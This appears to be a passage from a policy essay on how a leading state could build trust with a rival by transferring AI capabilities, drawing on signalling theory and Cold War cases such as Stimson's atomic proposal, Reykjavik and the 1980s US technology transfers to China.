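If officials are more rational than students, the students' response to higher stakes is good evidence that officials would respond in the same direction. But the students' low rates of cooperation may then make reassurance between governments look harder than it is. Yoder and Haynes accept this limit, but note that the differences earlier research found between students and military officers came from realistic scenarios, where the two groups may differ more than in an abstract game. Their subjects studied economics in a highly ranked programme and seem to have understood the rules.

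The laboratory was also easier than real diplomacy in that players knew the exact stakes and the exact chance that their partner was benign, and could see at once whether the partner had cooperated. A government that receives a model knows none of these things precisely. But it has spies, diplomats and years of experience with the leader, whereas each student had to judge a stranger by one move. The direction of the results should therefore carry over to governments better than the percentages do.

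### How people weigh friendly and hostile acts

The subjects' pessimism fits the negativity bias that Johnson and Tierney (2019) describe in *Bad World*, a subconscious tendency for bad news to influence judgement more than good news. They argue that this bias leads governments to exaggerate threats, gamble to avoid losses and remember failures more readily than successes. They trace these habits in Germany's conduct in the First World War.

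One hostile act by the leader can therefore cancel several friendly ones. If a friendly step multiplies the odds that the leader is benign by 1.5, a hostile act of the same weight should divide them by 1.5. But a recipient that counts bad news twice divides them by 2.25, so the leader needs two friendly steps to get back to where it started. The United States tightened its chip limits three days before the Shenzhen summit, so a gift of AI at the summit would first have had to offset that move.

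People's existing beliefs also affect how they interpret a gift. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) draws on research showing that people embrace information that fits their beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. Officials who already half trusted the leader may read too much into a gift, while those who distrusted the leader look for a trick. The leader could ask the recipient to let its most suspicious officials test the model, because other sceptics would find their approval more convincing.

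### The cost of always answering in kind

If the recipient strictly answers cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility, as many diplomats would advise, hostile states have a strong reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about their aims (Haynes and Yoder, 2024, *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*). The paper also finds that reciprocating less strictly makes cooperative acts more informative, but the recipient loses some of the cooperation it could have had from hostile states in the meantime.

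In the example of the flaw-finding model, a hostile leader would lose 7 by sharing it and gain 5 in trust, so it holds back. If the recipient promises to repay any such gift with minerals worth 3, the hostile leader's gain rises to 8 and it shares. The recipient gets the model but learns nothing about the leader's aims. If the recipient repays only half of such gifts, the minerals add 1.5 on average, for a total gain of 6.5, and the hostile leader still holds back. Receiving the model is then good evidence that the leader is benign.

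A recipient that needs the model urgently may reasonably prefer the first policy, but one deciding whether to trust the leader with something larger should prefer the second. Both differ from the exchange in Kydd's game because a guaranteed repayment removes the leader's risk, so the recipient learns much less.

### Osgood's plan

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, as a way for one side to start reducing tension without waiting for a treaty. A state announces a series of small conciliatory steps, explains their purpose and invites the other side to respond however it chooses. It carries out each step on schedule and continues for some time even without a response. If the other side reciprocates, the state takes larger steps. If the other side takes advantage, the state resists firmly enough to restore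 its position, then tries again. The state keeps enough military strength throughout to retaliate.

President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this period "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it supported the approach. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only months earlier, so they might have reached agreement anyway.

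Osgood kept the early steps small so that a benign state could take them without much risk, but on Kydd's theory a hostile state can do the same. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible leaders are benign, and that 12 of them would take a certain small step, as would 32 of the 80 hostile leaders. The step raises the recipient's trust from 0.20 to 0.27. If the leader then takes another step of the same size, trust may not rise at all, because a hostile leader who has begun to pose as benign has good reason to continue. If the second step is instead large enough that 80 per cent of the remaining benign leaders take it but only 30 per cent of the remaining hostile ones do, about ten of each are left and trust rises to 0.50.

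Osgood's plan therefore depends on the steps getting larger. If a leader only released an outdated model every six months, a hostile leader could do the same indefinitely.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War are the best case for Kydd's theory. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The pause lasted about eighteen months, but Washington kept testing and largely dismissed it as propaganda. In his 2005 book, Kydd identifies the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 as the first important costly signal. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

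Gorbachev then took larger steps. In December 1988 he announced he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops, and by February 1989 he had withdrawn the army from Afghanistan. Later that year he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would have been very reluctant to accept these losses.

An exhausted but hostile Soviet Union might also have cut its army to save money. Saving money is a weaker explanation for the withdrawal from eastern Europe, because a hostile Soviet Union would have had little reason to give up its whole position there so quickly.

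Gorbachev's case supports taking larger steps over time, but it is weaker evidence for a capability transfer because he gave up forces, not technology. If the United States had turned out to be hostile, it would have faced a weaker Soviet army but would not have acquired new Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union was also in decline, and Yoder points out that a declining state's future intentions matter less to others because they will become less vulnerable to it with time. An AI leader would be trying to reassure a rival while its own power was growing.

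### Starting at home

Gorbachev had also begun to change Western opinion through domestic decisions. In December 1986 he released Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and dissident, from internal exile. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Gorbachev's government also let many more Jews emigrate and loosened controls on speech and private business. In May 1988 Ronald Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, said in Red Square that he no longer thought so. The missile treaty and the reforms overlapped, so historians can't cleanly separate their effects, but the reforms began to build trust before the treaty was signed.

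These reforms fit McManus's argument, as Penn State summarised it, because they gave Washington little to exploit. Gorbachev wanted a freer press to help him fight corruption, and he would have had that benefit whatever Washington did.

With Kydd's payoffs and a trust of 0.1, a step is convincing only if its size is between 0.20 and 0.25. If 40 per cent of what a state gains or loses by the step depends only on its own preferences, and the rest still depends on the rival, the lower limit stays at 0.20 but the upper limit rises to 2.5. Once that first share reaches half, a benign state will take a step of any size. The wider range means the two governments no longer have to agree almost exactly on how much they trust each other.

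This calculation assumes that a state's aims at home match its aims abroad, so a recipient should ask whether a domestic decision bears on what it fears. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried that its leader, Park Chung-hee, might be a communist agent. His harsh suppression of communists reassured them, even though it was illiberal. Similarly, Beijing would care less whether an American AI law protected privacy than whether it made a cyberattack on China harder to order.

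Even an imperfect domestic signal can make a transfer safe enough to consider. Suppose each government passes a law restricting its own military use of AI, which 80 per cent of benign governments would do but only 40 per cent of hostile ones. Trust on each side rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The range of α for the next step is then 0.36 to 0.57, about four times as wide as before. Sharing a model three months before its public release, which had an α of 0.41 in the earlier example, would have been too dangerous at first but now falls within the range, provided that the recipient gives something comparable in return.

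The leader has other ways to begin.

| First step | What a benign leader risks if the recipient is hostile | What a hostile leader gives up | Can the leader reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a flaw-finding model's weights | Attacks on its own networks | The use of many flaws | No |
| Sharing repairs for a list of flaws | Very little | Little, because it can leave flaws off the list | No |
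| Closing a unit that prepares cyberattacks | A weaker ability to retaliate | Part of its means of attack | Yes, over months or years |
| Requiring legislators to approve cyberattacks | A slower response in a crisis | Some freedom to attack without warning | Yes, but usually in public |
| Admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre | The loss of some secrets | Concealment at that site | It can expel them, but they keep what they learned |

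Sharing the weights is a poor first step between states that deeply distrust each other, because it permanently arms the recipient. But it is the only step in the table that gives the recipient a lasting way to find flaws for itself. A leader could therefore start with a law or an inspection and share a model once both sides have some reason to trust each other.

### A sequence for a transfer

1. **Choose the first step.** The leader should pick something that the recipient needs, that a hostile leader would want to keep and that it could survive giving to an enemy. A model that finds flaws only in power-grid equipment might qualify. A promise to share later, such as Reagan's offer of missile defences in 1986, would not. If the gift is too small, the recipient's laboratories may match it within weeks. If it is too large, the leader's own agencies may strip it down before it leaves the country.

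2. **Announce its purpose.** The leader should say publicly, before delivery, why it chose this capability and what it is giving up. Publicity can also create pressure for a reply, as public opinion seems to have done when the Eisenhower administration responded to Soviet advances in the 1950s. The announcement has failed if the recipient's officials attribute the gift to sales or to a shared enemy, or if the leader's own ministers contradict one another about its purpose.

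3. **Say what reply is sought.** Osgood left this to the other side, but an open invitation makes the reply hard to recognise. The leader could name several acceptable replies, such as admitting inspectors to a laboratory or removing hidden software from the leader's power grid. Each should be visible and should cost a hostile recipient more than a benign one. A poor request will bring an offer of something the recipient was going to do anyway, or a claim to have replied in a way that nobody can check.

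4. **Wait.** The recipient needs time to search the model for backdoors and to argue about what the gift means. A deadline of a few weeks would penalise careful inspectors, while an open-ended wait lets both governments avoid a decision. The leader should set a date, perhaps six months away, and avoid unnecessary hostile acts until then. If its officials keep postponing the date without any sign of a reply, the step has probably failed.

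5. **Read the reply.** Before the reply arrives, the leader's analysts should write down what they would expect from a benign recipient and from a hostile one. This makes it harder for them to interpret any reply as proof of what they already believed. They should also expect some benign recipients to stay silent. Suppose benign recipients fail to reply 43.4 per cent of the time, as often as Yoder and Haynes's subjects wrongly defected, and hostile ones fail to reply 70 per cent of the time. Silence then lowers the leader's trust from one in three to 0.24, while a reply raises it to 0.49. Analysts who treat silence as certain proof of hostility, or any reply as certain proof of goodwill, have misread the evidence.

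6. **Enlarge or stop.** After a good reply, the next step should be larger, since repeating the first one proves little. After silence, the leader might try one more step of a different kind, preferably one that it can reverse. It should stop if the recipient uses the model to attack its networks, or accepts gift after gift and only asks for more. The recipient may see even a justified stop as a hostile act, so the leader should explain at the start what would end the series. Before each larger step, it should ask whether it could live with a hostile recipient that held everything sent so far, including the next gift. If it couldn't, it should stop, even if the last reply was friendly.

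## American offers to share with the Soviet Union in 1945 and 1986

The United States considered sharing the atomic bomb with the Soviet Union in 1945 and missile defence in 1986. Either technology might have let the United States dominate its rival. Both times the talks ended before anyone delivered anything, but the records show what American officials were willing to give up and when, and what Soviet leaders thought of the idea.

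### Stimson's proposal

On 11 September 1945 Henry Stimson, who was about to retire as secretary of war, handed Truman a plan for approaching Moscow about the bomb. In July he had hoped to use America's head start to get the Soviets to loosen their police state. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) and its covering letter, he explained that he had changed his mind because the Soviets would resent a demand for reform, which would make reform less likely.

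Stimson wanted the United States to offer to stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It might also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one without the others' consent. He added, more tentatively, that the three could exchange future discoveries about commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy.

Stimson was mainly offering restraint, with a small capability transfer to follow. He did not propose to explain how to build a bomb, as his deputy and successor, Robert Patterson, pointed out when he backed the plan in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*.

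Experts had told Stimson that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without help in four to twenty years. He thought the exact date mattered much less than whether the Soviets would by then be willing partners. He admitted that an early approach might let them produce bombs "a little sooner". But if the United States kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he thought the Soviets would grow more suspicious of American motives and work harder on a bomb of their own.

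Stimson wrote that the chief lesson of his long life was that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". In Kydd's game, trusting a hostile state does not make it trustworthy, but trusting a frightened benign state can, because an offer that calms it can change its behaviour without changing its aims. Whether Stimson's maxim was good or dangerous advice therefore depended on whether Stalin was mostly afraid. Stimson did not claim to know, and conceded that the United States might be gambling on Soviet good faith.

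The halt he proposed was also less generous than it looked. The United States had working factories and trained staff, while the Soviet Union was years from its first bomb. If both stopped and the agreement later collapsed, the Americans could resume production quickly, but the Soviets would have lost time they needed to develop a bomb. A hostile American government might therefore have proposed the same halt. It would have been less happy to promise not to use a bomb without Soviet consent, but it could have broken that promise.

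Stimson cared most that the offer come from the United States, with British backing, and go straight to Moscow. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a scheme from a conference of many small nations, and would be less likely to respond sincerely after a string of threats.

### The cabinet and the public

Truman's cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to OSTI's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the members talked mostly about sharing information on the bomb, although the core of the plan was a direct approach to Moscow. James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, called the bomb "the property of the American people" and opposed giving it away without their approval.

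In polls late that month, some 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations. Stimson had not proposed sharing the secrets of bomb-making, so the polls did not measure support for his plan. But they do suggest what Truman would have risked by making any offer that opponents could describe as giving away the bomb. Moscow could have seen that risk as a sign that he was serious, but not that his intent was benign, because a hostile president would have run the same risk with voters.

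James Byrnes, the secretary of state, opposed any cooperation with the Soviets on atomic energy. He expected the American monopoly to make them easier to deal with at a foreign ministers' conference in London that month. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, asked him there whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket", and the conference achieved little.

Truman had told Stimson that "we must take Russia into our confidence", but he never fully committed to the plan. On 3 October he called for international arrangements to renounce the bomb, and named Britain and Canada, but not the Soviet Union, as partners for the first talks. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details with other nations. Stimson's idea had not reached Moscow as an offer, so it could not have reassured anyone there.

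### From a direct approach to the Baruch Plan

In November Byrnes asked Vannevar Bush for a new policy, and Bush proposed three stages. All nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information, such as industrial uses of atomic energy, and set up inspections. In the last stage, they would all agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union would join in proposing the scheme, but the negotiations would take place at the United Nations, which Stimson had warned against. OSTI notes that Byrnes liked this arrangement because he would not have to deal directly with the Soviets on matters of substance for some time.

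Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs "in the meantime". Bush and General Groves assumed it would keep making bomb material for the moment. Once the talks had reached a suitable point, Truman could announce an end to bomb production and have the material stored as bars for future power plants, with inspectors able to check it. They thought this would be partial proof of American good will. The proof would have been stronger before the talks, because during them the Soviets could have attributed the move to bargaining.

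In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, produced a detailed plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The committee's expert advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors alone could police national atomic programmes, since much of the work needed for a power plant is also needed for a bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among different countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, others would have plants of their own.

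This scheme went much further than Stimson's towards reducing V, the value of domination to a hostile leader. If it had worked, no state would have kept a lasting lead. But Acheson's committee explained that the United States could keep making bombs after it proposed the plan, and even after the authority opened, and would have to stop only at some later stage.

Truman's chosen representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Once the controls were working and the punishments settled, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all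 states would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban.

### Why Moscow saw a plan to keep the monopoly

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to make the first concessions, letting foreigners survey its uranium and visit its industrial sites while the United States kept its bombs, its factories and the knowledge of how to run them. Moscow also expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the authority, which would give them a large say in when one stage ended and the next began.

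Suppose the early inspections would have harmed the Soviet Union by 3 units and the final handover would have benefited it by 10. If Moscow saw only a 25 per cent chance that the Americans would reach the last stage, its expected gain would have been 2.5, less than the loss of 3, so it would have refused. A benign American government might have fully intended to finish, but a hostile one would also have liked the plan, because it could have mapped Soviet uranium and then found reasons to stay in the early stages.

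In October 1946 Molotov told the United Nations that the Baruch Plan was meant to secure an American monopoly of the bomb. He had his own reasons to object, since inspectors would have uncovered the Soviet bomb programme. Washington could hardly destroy its bombs in return for a Soviet promise that nobody could check. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. Smaller exchanges might have eased this problem, such as the United States putting one bomb in international custody for each group of sites the Soviets opened, but neither government's plan worked that way.

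At the end of December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further.

### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

Forty years later, Ronald Reagan treated this episode as evidence of American restraint. At the Reykjavik summit on 11 October 1986, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he reminded Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States had offered to put its nuclear weapons under international control when no other country had any. "We could have dictated to the whole world, but we didn't," he said. The next morning he added that the United States had made nineteen such offers and the Soviet Union had rejected them.

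Reagan now wanted to share missile defence. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in 1983, researched ways to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Reagan himself summarised Gorbachev's two worries about it. The first was that the weapons might be used to attack the Soviet Union, and the second was that the United States might strike first and then use its defences to stop Soviet retaliation. The second worry is about V, because a country that no longer feared retaliation would have much more to gain from trying to dominate its rival.

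The terms of the offer changed from one session to the next. In the first, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan proposed that both countries continue research within the limits of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. If either country wanted to go beyond those limits, it would test its system in front of the other's representatives. If the American system proved practical, the United States "would be obligated to share it", and the two governments would have two years to negotiate an agreement on sharing and on eliminating ballistic missiles. Reagan wanted to sign a treaty at once so that it would bind later presidents.

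That afternoon Reagan spoke of sharing "the benefits of strategic defense" along with eliminating ballistic missiles. The next morning, according to another *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) from the National Security Archive, he described a binding treaty on sharing the research itself. He said the United States would do this "out of our own self-interest", because a defence that everyone had would not threaten anyone. In the last session, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986), he said of the defences, "We will make it available to the Soviet side if it wants it."

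The promise to share research would have required the United States to give up more than the promise to share benefits. It could have shared the benefits of a shield by protecting Soviet cities with a system that Americans controlled and could switch off, which would have made the Soviet Union dependent on the United States. If it had shared the research, Soviet engineers could have built their own shield, and they would have learned how to get missiles past the American one. A hostile American government would have been much more reluctant to share the research.

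Reagan left the offer to share out of both draft agreements that he put to Gorbachev in the last session. The drafts dealt with cutting missiles, observing the treaty and allowing each side to deploy defences after ten years.

### The milk factories

Gorbachev had said on the first afternoon that he could not take Reagan's offer to share seriously. The United States would not give the Soviets oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", he said, according to the Office of the Historian. Handing over the products of high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

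Gorbachev judged a large promise by smaller decisions that he could observe. Suppose he initially saw a 20 per cent chance that Washington would share a working shield. A government willing to do that would probably sell dairy plants too, say 90 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for an unwilling government. A refusal to sell them would then cut his estimate that Washington would share the shield to 3 per cent.

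But the refusals had other causes. In December 1981, for example, Reagan suspended export licences for oil and gas equipment to punish Moscow over martial law in Poland. A president could do that and still want to share a defence that he believed would end the nuclear danger. If 40 per cent of governments willing to share would have refused the smaller sales, instead of 10 per cent, Gorbachev's estimate should have fallen only to 11 per cent, though he had good reason for doubt under either assumption.

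Internal White House papers suggest that sharing also served another purpose. Reagan's advisers had discussed how to protect SDI from later administrations, and he thought a treaty to share the knowledge at the moment of deployment "would lock SDI in", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Another *Editorial Note* from the same office includes talking points that National Security Council staff drafted two days after the summit, which described SDI as a defence for "the U.S. and our allies" and a "lever" that had got the Soviets talking about deep cuts.

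None of this shows that Reagan was lying. He returned to the idea in every session, and *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) calls the offer apparently sincere. But Gorbachev had to judge what the American government would do in the late 1990s, long after Reagan had left office.

The talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted that both sides confine their tests of space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), the Soviet record of the closing discussion, neither man mentions sharing. Yet Gorbachev's disbelief probably made the disagreement harder to settle. If he had expected Soviet engineers to receive the results, he would have had less to fear from American tests in space.

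### Five questions about the offers

| | Stimson's proposal, 1945 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Reagan's offer, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the United States hand anything over? | No, and it never made the offer to Moscow | No | No |
| When would it have given something up? | When all three governments agreed to stop making bombs | Mostly in the last stage | Once missile defence worked, perhaps ten years later |
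| Could it have backed out? | Yes, by making bombs again | Yes, until the last stage | Yes, until it delivered the technology |
| Would a hostile American government have offered the same? | Possibly, since a halt preserved its head start | Probably | Probably |
| What did smaller dealings suggest to Moscow? | Generous wartime aid, then a sudden cut | More bomb tests and stricter secrecy | Refusal to sell even civilian technology |

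A hostile government would have been more willing to promise to share a missile shield if the promise could later be broken. Suppose that sharing a working shield would have meant a loss of 10 for such a government. If it saw a 30 per cent chance of building one, and a 20 per cent chance that its successors would then keep the promise, its expected loss from making the promise was only 0.6. It would have made the promise even if the trust it gained was worth only 1. Reagan himself told Gorbachev that later leaders might find the system too costly and abandon it.

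The treaty Reagan wanted would have made the promise harder to break, but it had the weakness that Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The United States would have had to share only after the Soviet Union had destroyed its missiles and the American defence was working, when Moscow would have had fewer ways to punish a breach. The bargain was fairer than the Baruch Plan because the United States would have destroyed its own missiles too, although, as Gorbachev pointed out, it would still have had its bombers.

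The two countries' record of smaller dealings was most favourable in 1945. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion worth of supplies, even though many American officials distrusted the Soviets. Both countries feared Germany more than each other. In May 1945, days after Germany surrendered, Washington cut the supplies so abruptly that ships turned back at sea. Officials soon reversed part of the order, but Stalin complained to an American envoy about how brutally they had made the cut. He could reasonably conclude that American generosity had depended on a shared enemy.

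By the end of 1946 Moscow had less reason for optimism. The United States had exploded two more bombs in Pacific tests while the United Nations was debating the Baruch Plan, and Congress had restricted by law the sharing of atomic information even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. If Washington would not share with its closest ally, the Soviets had little reason to expect it to carry out the last stage of the plan.

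The United States was more open about the locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons. In the 1960s American officials discussed the locks publicly, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would fit its own. But even a hostile American government would have wanted to prevent an accidental Soviet launch, and a lock gave Moscow no new means of resisting American power. This openness is therefore little evidence that the United States would have shared technology that made the Soviet Union more powerful.

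### Whether a better offer could have worked

Historians disagree about how likely an agreement was in 1945 and 1946. Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975) traced the failure to the war, when Roosevelt and Churchill chose secrecy and rejected the physicist Niels Bohr's advice to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready. On this account, Truman inherited the policy of secrecy after the best opportunity had passed. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. David Holloway, who drew on Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans had told him.

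Holloway's case is strong on the question of control. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum, and he already knew from his spies that the Americans and British were hiding the project from him. A friendlier letter from Truman would probably not have stopped him. But even if an offer had not prevented a Soviet bomb, it could have made Moscow less afraid of the American one. Stimson had something close to this in mind. He expected the Soviets to get the bomb eventually and wanted them to be cooperative when they did. The failure of the Baruch Plan is poor evidence against his idea, because the plan came nine months later, went through the United Nations and put the American concessions last.

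The doubts about the 1986 offer concern Washington as much as Moscow. Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had "pocketed" the offer to share instead of dismissing it. They expect that the American military and foreign policy establishment would have fought it fiercely, while the public in both countries and in Europe would have supported a deal. The generals resisted even the plan to abolish ballistic missiles, presenting huge estimates of the cost of replacing them with conventional forces. Within weeks, the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and removed the adviser managing the follow-up.

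The Soviets might not have valued the gift much anyway. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat a missile shield cheaply, and he told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build one itself. Sharing the shield would have given Moscow knowledge it could use against the American system, but not a defence it particularly wanted. A leader who chooses what to share based on what they value most can easily offer something the rival values much less.

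Neither case shows how the Soviets would have reacted to a real transfer, because the Americans never made one. The failures also have too many possible causes to be blamed on the idea of sharing. Stalin wanted a bomb, American voters opposed giving away secrets, and Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on where to test. The two cases do support the narrower point that a rival will discount a promise to share later if the rival has to give something up first and has seen the other side refuse much smaller requests. During the overnight talks at Reykjavik, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American experts that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept them.

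Gorbachev could have tested the offer without that much trust. He might have accepted Reagan's promise and immediately asked for something small, such as places for Soviet observers at the next SDI test, or a milk factory. If Washington had refused, he would have lost nothing and confirmed his suspicion. If it had delivered, he would have had his first evidence that Reagan's government meant what the president said.

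## American technology transfers to China in the 1980s

The technology transfers to China in the 1980s are the main case in which Washington gave a former enemy militarily useful technology. Chinese and American soldiers had fought each other in Korea, and the United States had banned nearly all trade with China until the early 1970s. Yet by the time Gorbachev complained at Reykjavik that the United States would not even sell his country milk factories, Washington had agreed to sell China radar and computers for its fighter jets. American officials mostly wanted to show that the two countries stood together against the Soviet Union, and a state can show that without promising anything about how it will treat its partner later.

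### How the controls came down

The United States and its allies limited sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), an informal body whose members agreed on lists of restricted goods and had to approve exceptions together. During the Korean War they set stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. They dropped this "China differential" in 1957 but introduced a smaller one in 1969 to hinder Chinese nuclear tests, as Gong recounts in *Computers for China* (2025). By March 1975 the new differential covered only computers. China wanted them for weather forecasting, railway design and oil exploration, but American officials feared that the machines would also help China design warheads and aim missiles.

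The United States recognised China's communist government in January 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Within weeks Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, visited Beijing and offered China technology from Landsat D, an earth-observation satellite programme, that the United States would not sell to the Soviets. President Carter also opened the way for sales of "non-lethal" military equipment such as transport aircraft, helicopters and long-range radar, according to Aaron Friedberg's *Getting China Wrong*.

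Reagan went further. According to a cover note by Bremer (1981), his officials considered options in June 1981 that included removing China from COCOM's controls entirely, and agreed that looser rules would reflect an American interest in a "secure, friendly" and modernising China. They settled on a "two times" rule, under which China could buy goods roughly twice as advanced as those the Soviet Union could buy before it invaded Afghanistan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended dropping that limit in *Assessment of the Risks and Benefits in Technology Transfer to China* (1983), a study signed by their chairman, Vessey.

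In November 1983 the Commerce Department published rules that moved China from a category of its own, P, to category V, which included the NATO allies and other friendly countries. In *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China*, Nimmo (1984) expected officials to approve most exports routinely under the new rules. Commerce promised to clear goods on a "Green List" within 10 days.

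The allies had not agreed to this, however, and COCOM still had to approve almost every sale, which could take 60 to 90 days or longer. The Department of Commerce's *Technology Transfer Policy Towards the People's Republic of China* (1983), a secret memorandum, warned that China cases at COCOM might rise from 890 in 1983 to 4,000 in 1984 and clog the system. A French official sounded out for the memorandum asked in genuine puzzlement, "What is the U.S. up to?" and wondered what China would be like in 5, 10 or 15 years. Late in 1985 the allies agreed to let each government approve many of the less sensitive exports to China on its own.

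### Peace Pearl

The largest military sale was Peace Pearl, a programme to fit American avionics (aircraft electronics) to China's F-8 fighter. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, first offered it in Beijing in 1983. In April 1986 the administration told Congress it would sell 55 sets of equipment, with training and installation, for about $550 million. It was only the second arms deal between the two governments, according to Associated Press' *U.S. Agrees to Sell China Electronics to Update Jets*. The first was a $98 million sale of equipment to make artillery shells.

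The Pentagon said the sale of equipment for China's F-8 fighter would improve the security of "a friendly country". *U.S. to Sell Peking Jet Fighter Gear*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Senator Barry Goldwater, a long-standing supporter of Taiwan, attacked the sale. The F-8 was an interceptor, built to shoot down aircraft entering Chinese airspace. In the 1980s that mainly meant Soviet aircraft, though Taiwan's pilots also had to take the F-8 into account.

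### A message meant for Moscow

In his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, written in December 1979 before his trip, Brown opposed selling arms to China for the moment but also opposed ruling out sales. He wanted Moscow to believe that, however little Washington had done with the Chinese so far, "we could do much more". He hoped a few modest projects would show the Soviets what might follow if they kept expanding.

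A small transfer worked well for this purpose because the technology Washington held back served as the threat. But when a leading state is trying to reassure the recipient, anything it holds back gives the recipient a reason to doubt its intentions.

The transfers also signaled to Beijing that Washington wanted China strong enough to resist the Soviet Union. By 1984, American officials also hoped that buying American equipment would give the Chinese army "a vested interest" in lasting relations, according to a declassified military history published by the Nautilus Institute. That aim is closer to creating dependence than to giving up power.

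Reagan's officials took care not to weaken the American position against China itself. The White House's *Munitions/Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (1981), a directive from September of that year, allowed them to consider defensive weapons and even some shared production. But it told them to keep risks to a minimum in four areas:

- nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them
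- anti-submarine warfare
- electronic warfare
- intelligence gathering

It also told them not to add significantly to China's power to attack or to send forces far from home.

Help in these areas would have hurt a hostile United States the most. If China had learned to find American submarines, for example, Washington would have lost one of its safest ways of attacking Chinese ships and ports. Washington instead chose transfers for which d, the extra loss to a hostile leader in the test described earlier, was close to zero. That was prudent, since nobody knew how China would behave in twenty years, but it meant Beijing could learn little from the transfers about American restraint.

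American war planners did not assume restraint either. In 1984, the year Weinberger and his Chinese counterpart signed secret minutes on military technology, the Joint Chiefs used their planning guidance to tell the Pacific Command to draft a plan for using nuclear weapons against Chinese forces able to operate abroad. They dropped the requirement from the guidance for 1985. The requirement shows that Washington could arm China and plan against it in the same year, though it doesn't prove hostility.

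The transfers were hard to interpret because the United States and China both feared the Soviet Union. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 0.3 probability that the United States was benign towards China. Given the shared threat, perhaps 80 per cent of benign American governments and 70 per cent of hostile ones would have sold the avionics, because even a government that hoped to dominate China one day could use its help in the meantime. The sale would then raise the probability only to 0.33. If the Soviet Union had threatened neither country, perhaps 30 per cent of benign governments and 5 per cent of hostile ones would have made the same sale, and the probability would have risen to 0.72.

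### Strategy or business

A former State Department official quoted by Friedberg said the motive for loosening controls was "overwhelmingly strategic" and had nothing to do with commerce. The internal papers are mostly consistent with his account. The Joint Chiefs, for instance, supported Chinese development as long as it kept China a counterweight to Soviet power.

Business interests were present from the start, though. In 1969 the State Department argued that looser rules would help American companies compete with European and Japanese ones for the Chinese market. Gong shows that competition to sell computers helped weaken COCOM's restrictions in the 1970s, and Nimmo lists profits for American companies as one of two main aims of the 1983 rules. American high-technology exports to China grew about thirtyfold by the end of the 1980s.

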